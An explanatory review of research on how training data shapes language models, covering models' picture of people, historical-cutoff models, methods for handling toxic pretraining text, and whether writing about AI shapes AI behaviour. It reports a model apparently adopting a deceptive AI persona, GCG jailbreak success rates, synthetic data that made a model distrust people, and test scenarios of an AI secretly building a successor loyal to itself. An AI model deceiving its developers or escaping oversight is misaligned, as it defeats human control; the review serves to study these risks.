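*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested how twelve models play economic games themselves, rather than how they expect people to play. In repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player can cooperate or betray the other, studies of people report cooperation rates between 20% and 50%. Every model fell outside that range, either cooperating far more or not at all. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, people's contributions usually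 decline. A simple program that cooperates only as much as others do reproduced this decline, but only one of eleven models did.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and found that cooperation varied with the developer and the model's generation. Developers train on much of the same web text, so post-training probably accounts for a good part of that variation. How a chatbot plays is therefore a poor guide to what it learned about people in pretraining.

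### Exaggerated partisans

*Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) asked models to predict how Democrats and Republicans answer questions about policy and morality. Nearly all of them exaggerated the difference between the parties, and by more than people do when they guess. Llama 3 8B was a notable exception.

Newer models have the same problem. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents and asked them to answer as those people would. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times as large as the real one. Simulated people's answers on one issue also predicted their answers on others better than real people's answers do.

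GPT-6.1 Sol was the most extreme on every measure. The spread of opinion within each of its simulated parties was only 41% of the spread among the party's real members. It answered all the questions for each simulated person at once, which may have made the answers more consistent. But the exaggeration appears in several model families, in different surveys and in both 2025 and 2026, so it is a more stable finding than the results on gambles.

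The cause could be pretraining, because people who write about politics are rarely typical voters, or the prompt, because a short profile with a party label encourages stereotyped answers. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) tested the second possibility by giving base models a long life story, often more than 20,000 tokens, instead of a short profile. With Mistral Small, this reduced the distance between simulated and real answers from 0.174 to 0.080 for Democrats and from 0.215 to 0.136 for Republicans.

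The same study looked at how partisans see their opponents, including whether they think the other side would use violence or break the law to win. The models overstated partisan bias by more than 50% when using another method of building characters, called Generative Agent. Base models therefore contain a more varied picture of partisans than a short prompt brings out, which suggests that at least part of the stereotype comes from how researchers prompt the models.

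### How to get a cynical answer

A badly chosen question can make almost any model sound cynical. In October 2026, ModelCompare's *Every AI model has the same "controversial" take on humans* asked 12 chatbots, three times each, for their most controversial opinion of people and told them not to hedge. One reply was a refusal, and ModelCompare counted 29 of the other 35 as the same opinion, that people care more about belonging to a group than about truth.

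The question asks for something provocative, so a model has good reason to leave out the ordinary view that people are a mix of good and bad. The answers show what the models treat as a good example of a controversial remark, and popular psychology is full of such remarks about tribes and self-deception. The answers therefore reveal little about the models' general view of people.

ModelCompare also grouped the answers loosely. It counted GPT-6 Astra's remark that people make "convenience look like principle" under belonging, though the remark has nothing to do with it. One of Claude Opus 5.5's answers was that people are far more decent than they believe. A better test would ask for predictions about particular situations and compare them with what people did, as Capraro and colleagues did three years earlier.

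### Can text change what a model expects of people?

For *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) wrote four sets of about 12,000 synthetic documents, including news articles, research papers and forum threads, on how people use AI assistants. The sets described the same tasks but gave users different motives. Most users wanted to help others in one set and to exploit them in another. The other two sets described people who pursued legitimate goals of their own or simply wanted to finish the task. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-32B, a post-trained model, on each set and measured the result.

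The copy trained on documents about exploitative users came to rate the world as less good and less safe, and people in general as less trustworthy. It attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies. These beliefs began to shift when the hostile documents made up only 1% of the training tokens.

The researchers also had the models play a trust game. The model starts with $10 and chooses how much to send to another player. That amount is tripled, and the other player may return some of it. The suspicious copy sent 8 cents on average to a person with a record of keeping nearly everything, but $7.19 when a random device with the same record controlled the return. Its distrust was therefore aimed at people, not just a general reluctance to take risks.

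In other results, the copies' beliefs and behavior didn't match. When the players had no record, both the suspicious copy and the trusting one sent more money than the original model, even though the suspicious copy expressed less trust in a questionnaire. In a repeat with Olmo 3.1, the suspicious copy sent a stranger $1.10 and the trusting copy sent $3.40, but the suspicious copy expected slightly more back if it sent everything.

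The experiment is good evidence that text about people can change a model's expectations, but it doesn't show how much ordinary pretraining changes them. The documents repeatedly stated the same finding about users, and they were added at the end of training. Even at 1%, that is a stronger message than a similar share of angry forum posts, most of which don't claim to describe people in general.

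### Models that have read only old text

Several research teams have tested what a corpus does more drastically, by training models from scratch only on text written before a chosen year. Ranke-4B, a family of models by Göttlich, Loibner, Jiang and Voth, has cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes similar models trained on Polish text from before 1918, reports that the Ranke models have 4 billion parameters and were trained on 80 billion tokens.

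Models in the same family with different training cutoffs are useful to compare. The training text for a model that stops in 1946 includes accounts of both world wars, which are missing from the text for one that stops in 1913. If the developers train them in the same way, any difference in how they write about empire, war or Germany must come from the added decades of text. Telling a modern chatbot to write as if it were 1913 isn't equivalent, because its training text still covers later events. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), about a model of classical Chinese, cites an argument by Underwood and others that neither prompting nor fine-tuning removes such anachronisms.

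An early example was GPT-1914, a small model trained on books published between 1880 and 1914 at an estimated cost of $1,440. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), researchers gave it and GPT-4o passages from books of the period to continue. GPT-1914 was less coherent than GPT-4o but much better at reproducing the period's style. Asked to continue a passage about photography, it wrote about collodion, gelatine plates and the temperature of the room.

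Researchers can check a model's cutoff date by measuring how well the model predicts text from before and after it. The table gives figures from *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which introduced TypewriterLM, a model trained on 54 billion tokens of English. Bits per byte is a form of training loss adjusted for text length, so a lower number means better prediction.

| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Bits per byte before cutoff | Bits per byte after cutoff |
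|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8 billion | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 |

Every model predicts later text less well, which is expected if its training corpus contains no later text. But the modern Llama model's prediction error increases by as large a proportion as that of any historical model, and later text may be harder to predict for other reasons. *Lüshi-1840* therefore recommends comparing the increase with that of a control model.

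Turning a historical model into a chatbot can alter what it learned. One conversational version of TypewriterLM predicts text from before 1913 about as well as the base model, at 1.227 bits per byte. Another scores 1.958, which is worse than the base model's result on text from after its cutoff. Anyone questioning such a model about its period needs to check that the conversational training hasn't changed its answers.

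These measurements concern style and prediction, so they are only indirect evidence about opinions. Still, historical models are the clearest case of a corpus limiting a model's outlook, because a model can't learn a view from an event or argument that nobody had yet written about. They also inherit the gaps in the historical record. Books from 1913, for example, contain far more writing by people who employed servants than by servants.

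## Does leaving out toxic text make a better-behaved model?

In June 2022, the AI researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher released a model called GPT-4chan. Kilcher had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI, on the public dataset of /pol/ posts. The model wrote much as the board's users do, with jokes and conspiracy theories among the racist, sexist and homophobic abuse. Kilcher then connected it to a bot that posted on /pol/ without supervision, and most of the people who argued with it didn't know it was a machine.

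Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face, where anyone could download it. Hugging Face first restricted access and then disabled it, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, joined the discussion on the model's page. More than 300 technology experts signed a petition condemning the deployment.

GPT-4chan is weaker evidence about the effects of training data than it seems. In the last stage of training, Kilcher used only text from /pol/, and he did no post-training afterwards, so the model predictably wrote like /pol/. Developers of assistants are instead deciding whether to filter out toxic pages that make up a few percent of their corpus, and they do post-training later. Filtering might make the base model more polite but leave the finished assistant no better, or even make it worse.

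### Adding 4chan on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested both stages together. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model with a billion parameters, from scratch on C4 and 4chan text, varying the 4chan share between versions from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points. Every version's training data included about 20 billion tokens of C4, so adding 4chan text did not reduce the amount of clean text. They trained each version twice, from different random starting points.

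They then gave the models 3,000 openings from each of two collections. ToxiGen contains benign and hostile statements about 13 demographic groups. Researchers use Real Toxicity Prompts, a collection of unfinished sentences from web pages, to test how readily a model produces toxic continuations. Google's Perspective tool scored the toxicity of the continuations, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

Without any post-training, models trained on more 4chan text generally produced more toxic output. The model trained on 10% 4chan text averaged 49.5 on ToxiGen, compared with 41.4 for the model trained on C4 alone. The added text did not visibly reduce general knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2% with no 4chan text and 32.8% with 20%. Guessing would score 25%, so these are weak models and the small gain may be noise.

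After most kinds of treatment, the order reversed. The table compares the C4-only model with the 10% model. The loss is measured on ordinary web text, so a rise means the treatment made the model worse at predicting that text.

| Treatment | ToxiGen: C4 only | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts: C4 only | Real Toxicity Prompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: C4 only | Loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
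| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

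The DPO result matters most in practice because developers use DPO on real assistants. It brought the 4chan model down to 27.5 on ToxiGen, while the C4-only model stayed at 38.9. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the 4chan model's score was less than half the C4-only model's. With supervised fine-tuning, the 4chan model's advantage on ToxiGen was less than two points. DPO may have produced a larger advantage because it also uses rejected answers, and a model that represents toxicity clearly can make better use of the contrast.

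Steering changes a model's activations while it is writing. Li and colleagues found the 30 attention heads (small components that pass information between positions in the text) whose activations best distinguish toxic text, and shifted those activations in the non-toxic direction. Strong steering lowered the 4chan model's ToxiGen score to 2.6, the lowest in the study, but raised its loss from 2.62 to 3.23. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. It rose from about 14 to 25, so the model had become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

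A fairer comparison is between versions with similar fluency. The 4chan model with medium steering and the C4-only model with strong steering have almost the same loss, 2.85 and 2.88. The 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen, at 8.2 against 19.8, but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts, at 14.3 against 13.3. Li and colleagues trained their toxicity probes on ToxiGen sentences, which may partly explain why the 4chan model does so much better there. With weak steering, though, the 4chan model does better on both collections and loses very little fluency.

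With steering, the benefit of adding 4chan data peaked at 10%. With DPO, the benefit was about the same at 10% and 15% and smaller at 20%.

The team also attacked the models with GCG, a method that searches for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 requests for the C4-only model and 82% for the 4chan model. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%, still high enough to worry anyone deploying either model. The steered models differed by 15 requests, and some of that difference may be chance.

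### Why would toxic text make toxicity easier to control?

Researchers often find that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activations. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles. Steering along one direction therefore affects other concepts too.

Li and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call entanglement. If v_i is the direction for concept i, scaled to length one, its entanglement is

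E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

The dot product of two such directions is the cosine of the angle between them. Entanglement is therefore the largest absolute cosine between one concept's direction and any other's. If the directions for toxicity and medical vocabulary have a cosine of 0.8, pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also pushes them 0.8 units away from medical vocabulary, and the model gets worse at writing about illness. If the cosine is 0.2, the side effect is a quarter as large. The formula uses the absolute value because opposite directions interfere with each other as much as identical ones.

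The team studied entanglement in a tiny network with four dimensions, trained on sequences from three artificial sources. Each source had four distinctive sequences, so the network had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. A standard result in geometry says that some pair of directions must then have a cosine of at least

√((12 − 4) ÷ (11 × 4)) ≈ 0.43

Entanglement was around 0.8 for most features. It was higher for features from a source that supplied little of the training data, and it fell towards the average as that source supplied more. By analogy, a model trained on very little abusive text might not clearly separate abuse from unrelated things.

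For Olmo-1B, Li and colleagues trained probes instead of measuring entanglement. Probes are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. Each probe used the activations of one attention head to classify ToxiGen sentences as toxic or harmless, with human annotators' judgments as the labels. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the C4-only model (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The difference is small but statistically clear. The 4chan model also had more heads whose probes were unusually accurate, and these are the heads that steering uses.

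A second test supported the same conclusion. Of the 50 vocabulary items closest to the toxicity direction, about 6 were toxic words in the C4-only model and about 11 in the 4chan model.

The toy network is evidence that rare concepts become entangled, and the probes are evidence that 4chan data gives a model a clearer representation of toxicity. Less entanglement could plausibly explain the clearer representation in Olmo-1B, but this is untested. The probe results also come from comparing the C4-only model with the 25% model, although the 10% model was the easiest to steer.

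### How far does the 4chan result carry?

Li and colleagues overstate the contrast between C4 and 4chan when they describe C4 as almost completely clean and 4chan as almost completely toxic. Mendu and colleagues classed about 2% of C4's pages as toxic, and Papasavva and colleagues found that only 37% of the /pol/ posts they scored were above 0.5 on Perspective. Much of what 4chan added must have been slang, quarrelling and ordinary chat. The experiment did not include a version with the same amount of text from a friendly forum, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from toxicity and how much from informal conversation.

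It is also unclear whether a model needs a certain share of toxic text or a certain amount. In these runs, 10% was about 2.2 billion tokens. The same share of Olmo 3's pretraining mix would be nearly 600 billion, far more than the whole /pol/ dataset contains. If the amount matters rather than the share, large corpora may already have enough. By the audit's corrected figure, 0.36% of FineWeb's pages promote hatred or violence. If those pages are of average length, they contain around 54 billion tokens, many times what Li and colleagues added. The experiment therefore gives more reason to avoid removing all abusive text than to download more of it.

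The outcome measure is narrow too. Every toxicity score in the table comes from Perspective, which missed about half of the toxic pages in the audit by Mendu and colleagues and tends to rate African American English as more toxic. A low score means only that the model is less rude in ways Perspective detects. The study doesn't measure whether the model is honest, whether it trusts people, or how it treats a group when it isn't using slurs. In the *Social Priors* experiment, documents written in the calm style of news and research made a model suspicious of people, and a toxicity filter would probably have let most of those documents through.

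### What does filtering cost?

The case for keeping toxic text began with an earlier and larger set of experiments, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different selections from C4 and The Pile. For some of the models, they removed every document above a chosen Perspective toxicity score.

Removing more toxic text from the training data made the models produce less of it. But it also made them worse at recognising toxicity, even after fine-tuning on examples of it. The models that recognised toxicity best were trained on data that left out the least toxic documents instead.

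Filtering also affected the model's performance on questions unrelated to toxicity. The strictest filter left 61% of C4 and lowered the model's average score on a large set of question-answering tests by 2.7%. A filter that left 86% lowered it by 1.2%. The mildest filter, which removed the 2% of documents with the highest toxicity scores, had no measurable effect.

Longpre and colleagues suggest that the models may have done worse because they had less text to learn from, but what a filter removes must matter as well as how much. A filter that removed low-quality pages left 73% of C4 and raised the average by 1.2%, and one that removed the least toxic 8% of documents raised it by 1.7%.

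Documents that score as toxic are often of high quality. In C4 they were two and a half times as long as average, and the pages that Google's word blocklist removed were also long. In The Pile, books had the most profanity and sexual content of any source, but they also scored high for quality. Leaving out books, about 7% of the text, reduced toxic output more than leaving out any other source of similar size, but it also lowered the average question-answering score by 2.7%. Leaving out The Pile's social sources, about 1% of the text, made almost no difference to toxic output. Blocking forums while keeping novels may therefore reduce toxic output less than a developer expects.

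Quality filters improved nearly every test score, but the models trained on the filtered text produced more toxic output.

These models had not been post-trained to act as assistants, so the study provides stronger evidence of filtering's drawbacks than of its benefits. Recognising abuse helps both a content moderator and an assistant that has to decline abusive requests. But a developer who wants a base model for writing children's stories might accept a small loss in general knowledge.

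### Rewriting the text

A developer can have another model rewrite a toxic page instead of deleting it. In *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), Jiang, Araújo and colleagues tried this at Google DeepMind on 100,000 pairs of /pol/ messages, each a post and a reply. They instructed Gemini 1.5 Pro to remove the toxic content and keep the rest. The average Perspective score fell from 0.19 to 0.13, slightly below the 0.14 for conversations that Gemini had invented. The rewritten messages were also much more varied than the invented ones.

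To check whether the rewritten posts kept the useful information, the team had Gemini extract facts from the original messages and turn them into quiz questions. A smaller Gemini model fine-tuned on the rewritten posts answered 92% of a 5,000-question sample correctly, a higher score than before the fine-tuning. So a model can learn facts from /pol/ without the abuse. But the team didn't report a score for a model fine-tuned on the raw posts, which would have shown how much information the rewriting lost.

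Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, use a more elaborate method. A model receives a hateful sentence and an instruction to rewrite it politely. A second, smaller model, which the team has trained on hate speech, reads along. At each step, the program finds the tokens that the hate-speech model considers much more likely than the rewriting model does, and makes the rewriting model less likely to choose them. The more the two models disagree, the more tokens the program suppresses and the harder it suppresses them. It produces several versions of each sentence this way and keeps the one with the best score:

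score = ½ × (1 − toxicity) + ½ × similarity to the original

The team fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the rewritten sentences and sampled 25 continuations of each test prompt. The share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation fell from 54% to 18%, compared with 42% for the best rival method. Rewriting with the instruction alone reduced the share only to 48%, so most of the improvement came from suppressing tokens. Hostility towards disabled people also fell, although the rewritten sentences didn't cover that category.

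The resulting models produced worse text. The variety of three-word sequences in GPT2-XL's output fell by about half. For Llama 2 7B, perplexity rose from 7.5 to 18.4, although its MMLU score fell only from 40.9% to 38.6%.

Shao and colleagues present this as a way to clean a pretraining corpus, but they fine-tuned models that had already learned from ordinary web text. Their results show that further training on rewritten sentences makes such a model less toxic, but not what a model would be like if it had never been trained on the originals. They also used the same classifier, Detoxify, to choose the rewritten sentences and to score the final models, which may make the method look better than it is.

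A rewriting method that preserves meaning may also turn a crude claim about an ethnic group into a polite one, and a classifier for rude language will not detect the problem. Readers might find the polite version more persuasive, and a model might learn the claim as ordinary information. Removing the prejudice along with the insults requires changing what the post says.

### Training against single tokens

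A developer can also keep the toxic text in the corpus and change how the model learns from it. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) estimate which tokens make toxic output more likely, then train the model to give those tokens a low probability.

The estimate uses influence functions, a mathematical method for predicting how a model's output would change if one training example counted slightly more. Coalson and colleagues first used them in the usual way, by removing the most influential documents and training again. Removing half of the corpus reduced toxicity by only a third and made the model's writing worse. High scores often went to ordinary words such as "the", which help with both toxic and harmless text.

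They therefore subtracted each token's influence on harmless continuations from its influence on toxic ones, and chose at most 2% of the tokens in the corpus, together with their immediate neighbours. In training, they changed the sign of the loss for those tokens:

L = −Σ log p(other tokens) + λ Σ log p(chosen tokens)

The first sum is the usual loss. The second is a penalty that falls as the model gives the chosen tokens less probability, and the team set its weight, λ, to 1. The model still uses the toxic passages as context to predict what comes next, but it learns not to generate them.

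The next table shows results for a one-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with four passes over a billion tokens. The model generated 25 continuations per prompt, and the Detoxify classifier scored their toxicity.

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Accuracy at predicting a passage's last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 18.7 | 50.9% |
| Removing documents with banned words | 44.8% | 18.5 | 49.8% |
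| Removing documents a classifier calls toxic | 35.7% | 18.6 | 49.1% |
| DPO on the unfiltered model | 43.3% | 19.1 | 54.4% |
| Penalising chosen tokens | 6.5% | 22.2 | 46.4% |
| Penalising chosen tokens, then DPO | 4.8% | 22.6 | 45.8% |

In this study, removing toxic documents worked better than DPO and hardly affected the quality of the writing. This is the best evidence here for simple filtering. But the model still produced a toxic continuation at least once for more than a third of the prompts, even though Coalson and colleagues filtered the training data with the same classifier they used to score the output. A model needs few examples of abuse to continue an abusive opening, as the mixture formula earlier would suggest.

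The penalty reduced toxicity far more than any filter but also reduced fluency more. When the team applied it to models that had already finished pretraining, toxicity fell by a similar factor and quality dropped much less. That weakens the case for intervening at the start of pretraining, at least with this method.

Coalson and colleagues conclude that their models avoid learning toxic concepts at all, and one of their tests suggests this. Toxic words become more probable from about the middle layers onwards in an ordinary model and in one trained with DPO, but stay improbable in every layer of the penalised model. However, they also found a direction in the penalised model's activations that distinguishes toxic prompts from harmless ones. When they shifted the activations the opposite way along it, the model continued every prompt with toxic text. A model that had learned nothing about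 toxicity couldn't do that. The penalised model seems to have learned to represent toxic text and to avoid producing it, which is closer to Li and colleagues' explanation of their own results than either paper's title suggests.

### Labelling the bad text

The simplest way to teach a model that some text is bad may be to label it in the training data. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used Detoxify to score every sentence in a sample of The Pile, then put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" before each one. They trained small models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens of this labelled text. To generate text, they began with the "good" marker.

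The output's average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The labelled models did about as well as ordinary ones on tests of language understanding. Filtering produced the second-largest drop in toxicity but lowered scores on those tests. A penalty on bad sentences, somewhat like the one in *IF-GUIDE*, made it hard to get abusive output from models but also made them much less accurate.

A short calculation explains why labelling and filtering have similar effects on ordinary output. Suppose 10% of the sentences that could follow some opening are abusive. A classifier labels 90% of those "bad", and makes the same mistake with 2% of the harmless ones. Among the sentences labelled "good", the abusive share is then

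(0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.98) ≈ 1.1%

A well-trained model that starts from the "good" marker should therefore be abusive about 1.1% of the time instead of 10%. If the developer had deleted every sentence labelled "bad", the remaining text would contain the same proportion of abuse. But the model trained with labels also learns from the "bad" sentences, so it learns what abuse looks like and can still use any facts they contain. In the experiment, Korbak and colleagues labelled sentences but filtered whole documents, which probably gave labelling a further advantage.

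The team also trained some models normally for half or nine-tenths of the run before introducing the markers. These models ended up more toxic and easier to provoke than the ones that had markers throughout. Even a tenth of the run was a lot of fine-tuning by the standards of the time. But this is weak evidence about a modern assistant, because the models were tiny and Coalson and colleagues found that their penalty worked about as well when it was added in later training.

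Labelling also leaves the model able to produce the unwanted behavior. Anyone who can put the "bad" marker before a prompt can ask for it directly, which matters if the developer publishes the model's weights. Even with the "good" marker, Korbak and colleagues found that an automated attacker drew more toxic answers in each of ten rounds, with no sign of levelling off.

Other tests of labelling have had mixed results. Li and colleagues tried two methods from 2023 by Prabhumoye and others, which add a toxicity score or a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post" to the training text. Both methods roughly halved toxicity on ToxiGen compared with the C4-only model, but made almost no difference on Real Toxicity Prompts.

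*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combines labels with several other changes to the corpus. It scores text for safety and tags harmful passages, and the model can later use the tag to steer its output towards safer continuations. It also places harmful material in new, synthetic context, and adds examples of refusals and texts for moral education. The new context can explain why a passage is bad, while a tag only marks it as bad. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites this work and that of Li and colleagues as evidence that some toxic content helps a model learn what to avoid. The two studies support that view in different ways, since Li and colleagues added 4chan posts without comment and relied on post-training to teach the model what to avoid.

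### Asking for the bad behavior

Labels can also help when a developer has to fine-tune a model on flawed examples. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) took 24,000 replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They chose replies that were both persuasive and toxic, and wanted a model to learn to persuade without becoming toxic.

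During training, the researchers added an instruction such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response" to each post and left the reply unchanged. They then tested the model, Qwen2-7B, without the instruction. With four of the five instructions they tried, it was less harassing than a model trained on the same replies with no instruction and only told to be respectful afterwards. Its replies were also slightly more persuasive, though another language model judged them and may have rated politer replies higher.

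A model learns to predict a reply from the text before it. If an insult follows an ordinary post, the model learns to insult people in ordinary conversations. If the insult follows a request for rudeness, the model can learn instead that requests for rudeness get rude replies. It could mostly predict this already, so training changes its ordinary behavior less, even though the data now contains a request for an insult as well as the insult.

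The persona selection model implies a similar answer. Suppose a nasty character would respond to an ordinary post with an insult half the time, and a helpful one would do so 1% of the time. Each such insult in the training data then favors the nasty character by 50 to 1. If the post comes with a request for an insult, and the nasty character complies 90% of the time and the helpful one 60%, the same insult favors the nasty character by only 1.5 to 1, so rudeness on request is weak evidence about character.

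Both explanations predict that an instruction works better the ruder it makes the original model. Wichers and colleagues found this pattern across the instructions they tried on the Reddit data, with a correlation of 0.69 between the two effects. The instruction that failed requested an insult in an unusual way, by asking for a reply that would "trigger a moderation API". Irrelevant instructions such as "Answer in English" also worked less well, so the benefit doesn't come merely from changing the prompt between training and use.

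The method has limits that matter for web text. The developer must be able to describe the bad behavior. In early experiments the protection seemed to weaken with longer training, and pretraining is very long. Using the method on harmless Reddit replies made the model worse at following instructions. The method can also make a model more willing to misbehave when asked. This happened in two of the six models the team tested across all its experiments, but not in the Reddit model, which was less harassing even when told to be mean.

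### When to remove, rewrite, label or keep

For text that is objectionable only for its tone, these experiments support a light filter. Removing the small fraction of documents with the worst scores has little downside, and Coalson and colleagues found that it makes a base model noticeably less toxic. Stricter filters start to remove novels, long articles and harmless writing in some dialects, and they leave the model less able to recognise abuse. Developers who plan to use DPO or a similar method afterwards have another reason to be cautious about strict filtering, since Li and colleagues found that the cleanest corpus gave the worst result at that stage. Their experiment should be repeated with a larger model, and with text from a friendly forum as a control, before anyone adds toxic text because of it.

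Rewriting makes most sense for pages with useful information in an ugly form, such as an accurate answer in an abusive thread. Jiang and colleagues estimate that rewriting a dataset could take up to a third of the computing needed to train on it, although using smaller models for the rewriting would reduce that amount and developers could reuse the result. Rewriting is least useful when the ugliness is itself the information. A model built to help historians should learn how propagandists wrote, and a polite version of a 1930s pamphlet would misrepresent that.

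Labelling toxic text allows the model to be used in more ways, which is an advantage while the developer controls it and a drawback once anyone can download it. Labelling also depends on a classifier that is right most of the time. In the audit by Mendu and colleagues, even GPT-4o missed about four in ten hateful pages, so a large amount of abuse would be labelled "good".

The answer changes when the danger lies in what a user could do with the text. An assistant that has read thousands of insults can still decline to write one, and tricking it into writing one does little harm because insults are easy to find. Even if its corpus had no insults, it could make up new ones from ordinary language. Instructions for making a weapon, however, depend on specific details that a model would struggle to work out alone, and tricking it into giving them even once could do serious harm. Understanding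 abuse helps a model avoid it, but the developer doesn't want the model to understand how to make a weapon.

Filtering seems to suit this second case. *Alignment Pretraining* cites 2025 work by O'Brien and others, who found that strict filtering of pretraining data can leave a model with very little knowledge of the technical topics the filter targets. The model will also be less useful to people who study those topics for good reasons, and it may still find some of the missing information if it can search the web. Text about how AI systems behave doesn't fit neatly into either case, because it can give a model both information about misbehavior and an example to follow.

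## Does writing about AI change how AI models behave?

Web text also describes AI, in novels about murderous computers, news stories about chatbots and research papers on how a machine might deceive its developers. When a developer tells a model that it is an AI assistant, the model can draw on these descriptions to predict what an AI assistant would do next.

Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, warned in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) that a model trained to predict blog posts about AI with bad goals may become more likely to adopt those goals. This hypothesis is called self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means acting against what a model's developers and users intend. Turner accepts that any capable model will learn that deception exists. His concern is that repeatedly reading "AI deceives" makes the model's own AI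 character more likely to deceive.

There was already some evidence for this in a commercial model. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Anthropic's report that Claude 4, during training, sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own published safety research. Anthropic thought this probably happened because transcripts from that research had entered the training data, and it had to take extra measures to remove the behavior.

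Turner also noticed that models' misbehavior matches earlier online predictions suspiciously well. The predictions may simply have been right, researchers may mainly find the behavior they look for, or the predictions may have helped cause the misbehavior. It is hard to tell these explanations apart by studying finished models, and Turner told Transformer that the hypothesis that the predictions contributed was still "pretty hypothetical".

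### Changing what a model reads about AI

For *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues at Geodesic Research, a group in Cambridge, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different accounts of AI. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text from DCLM and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, at a cost of about $35,000.

One version used ordinary data. For another version, the team used a blocklist to remove text about AI. The list caught any page containing a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "transformer", or a combination such as "robot" and "dangerous". It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including harmless pages such as a report on a public meeting about military ethics. The team repeated other pages to replace the removed text.

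Two more versions kept the ordinary data and added synthetic news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI always chose badly in one set and always chose well in the other. These documents made up only about 1% of the training tokens, but the ordinary corpus contained 46.5 billion tokens of AI-related text, as identified by the blocklist. The 5 billion synthetic tokens added in pretraining were about a tenth of all the AI-related text at that stage. They probably made up most of the text on the narrower subject of what an AI does when it could escape oversight.

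The test consisted of 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the same scenarios as the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they tested whether an effect carries over to new situations.

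The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. It includes extra versions trained on the synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only during a final billion tokens of training, half of which were synthetic. The results after post-training come from tests with a prompt instructing the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training data | Base model: article questions | Base model: textbook questions | Post-trained: article questions | Post-trained: textbook questions |
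|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Text about AI filtered out | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Bad examples throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67.2 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 38.0 |
| Bad examples at the very end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 |
| Good examples throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Good examples in midtraining only | 6.0 | 4.3 | 13.8 | 13.3 |
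| Good examples at the very end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 8.7 |

The ordinary base model chose the misaligned action on 45% of the article questions. Filtering reduced this to 31%, and adding good examples throughout training reduced it to 9%. Both changes also lowered the rate on the textbook questions. Adding bad examples throughout training raised the rate to 51% on the article questions but made no difference on the textbook questions.

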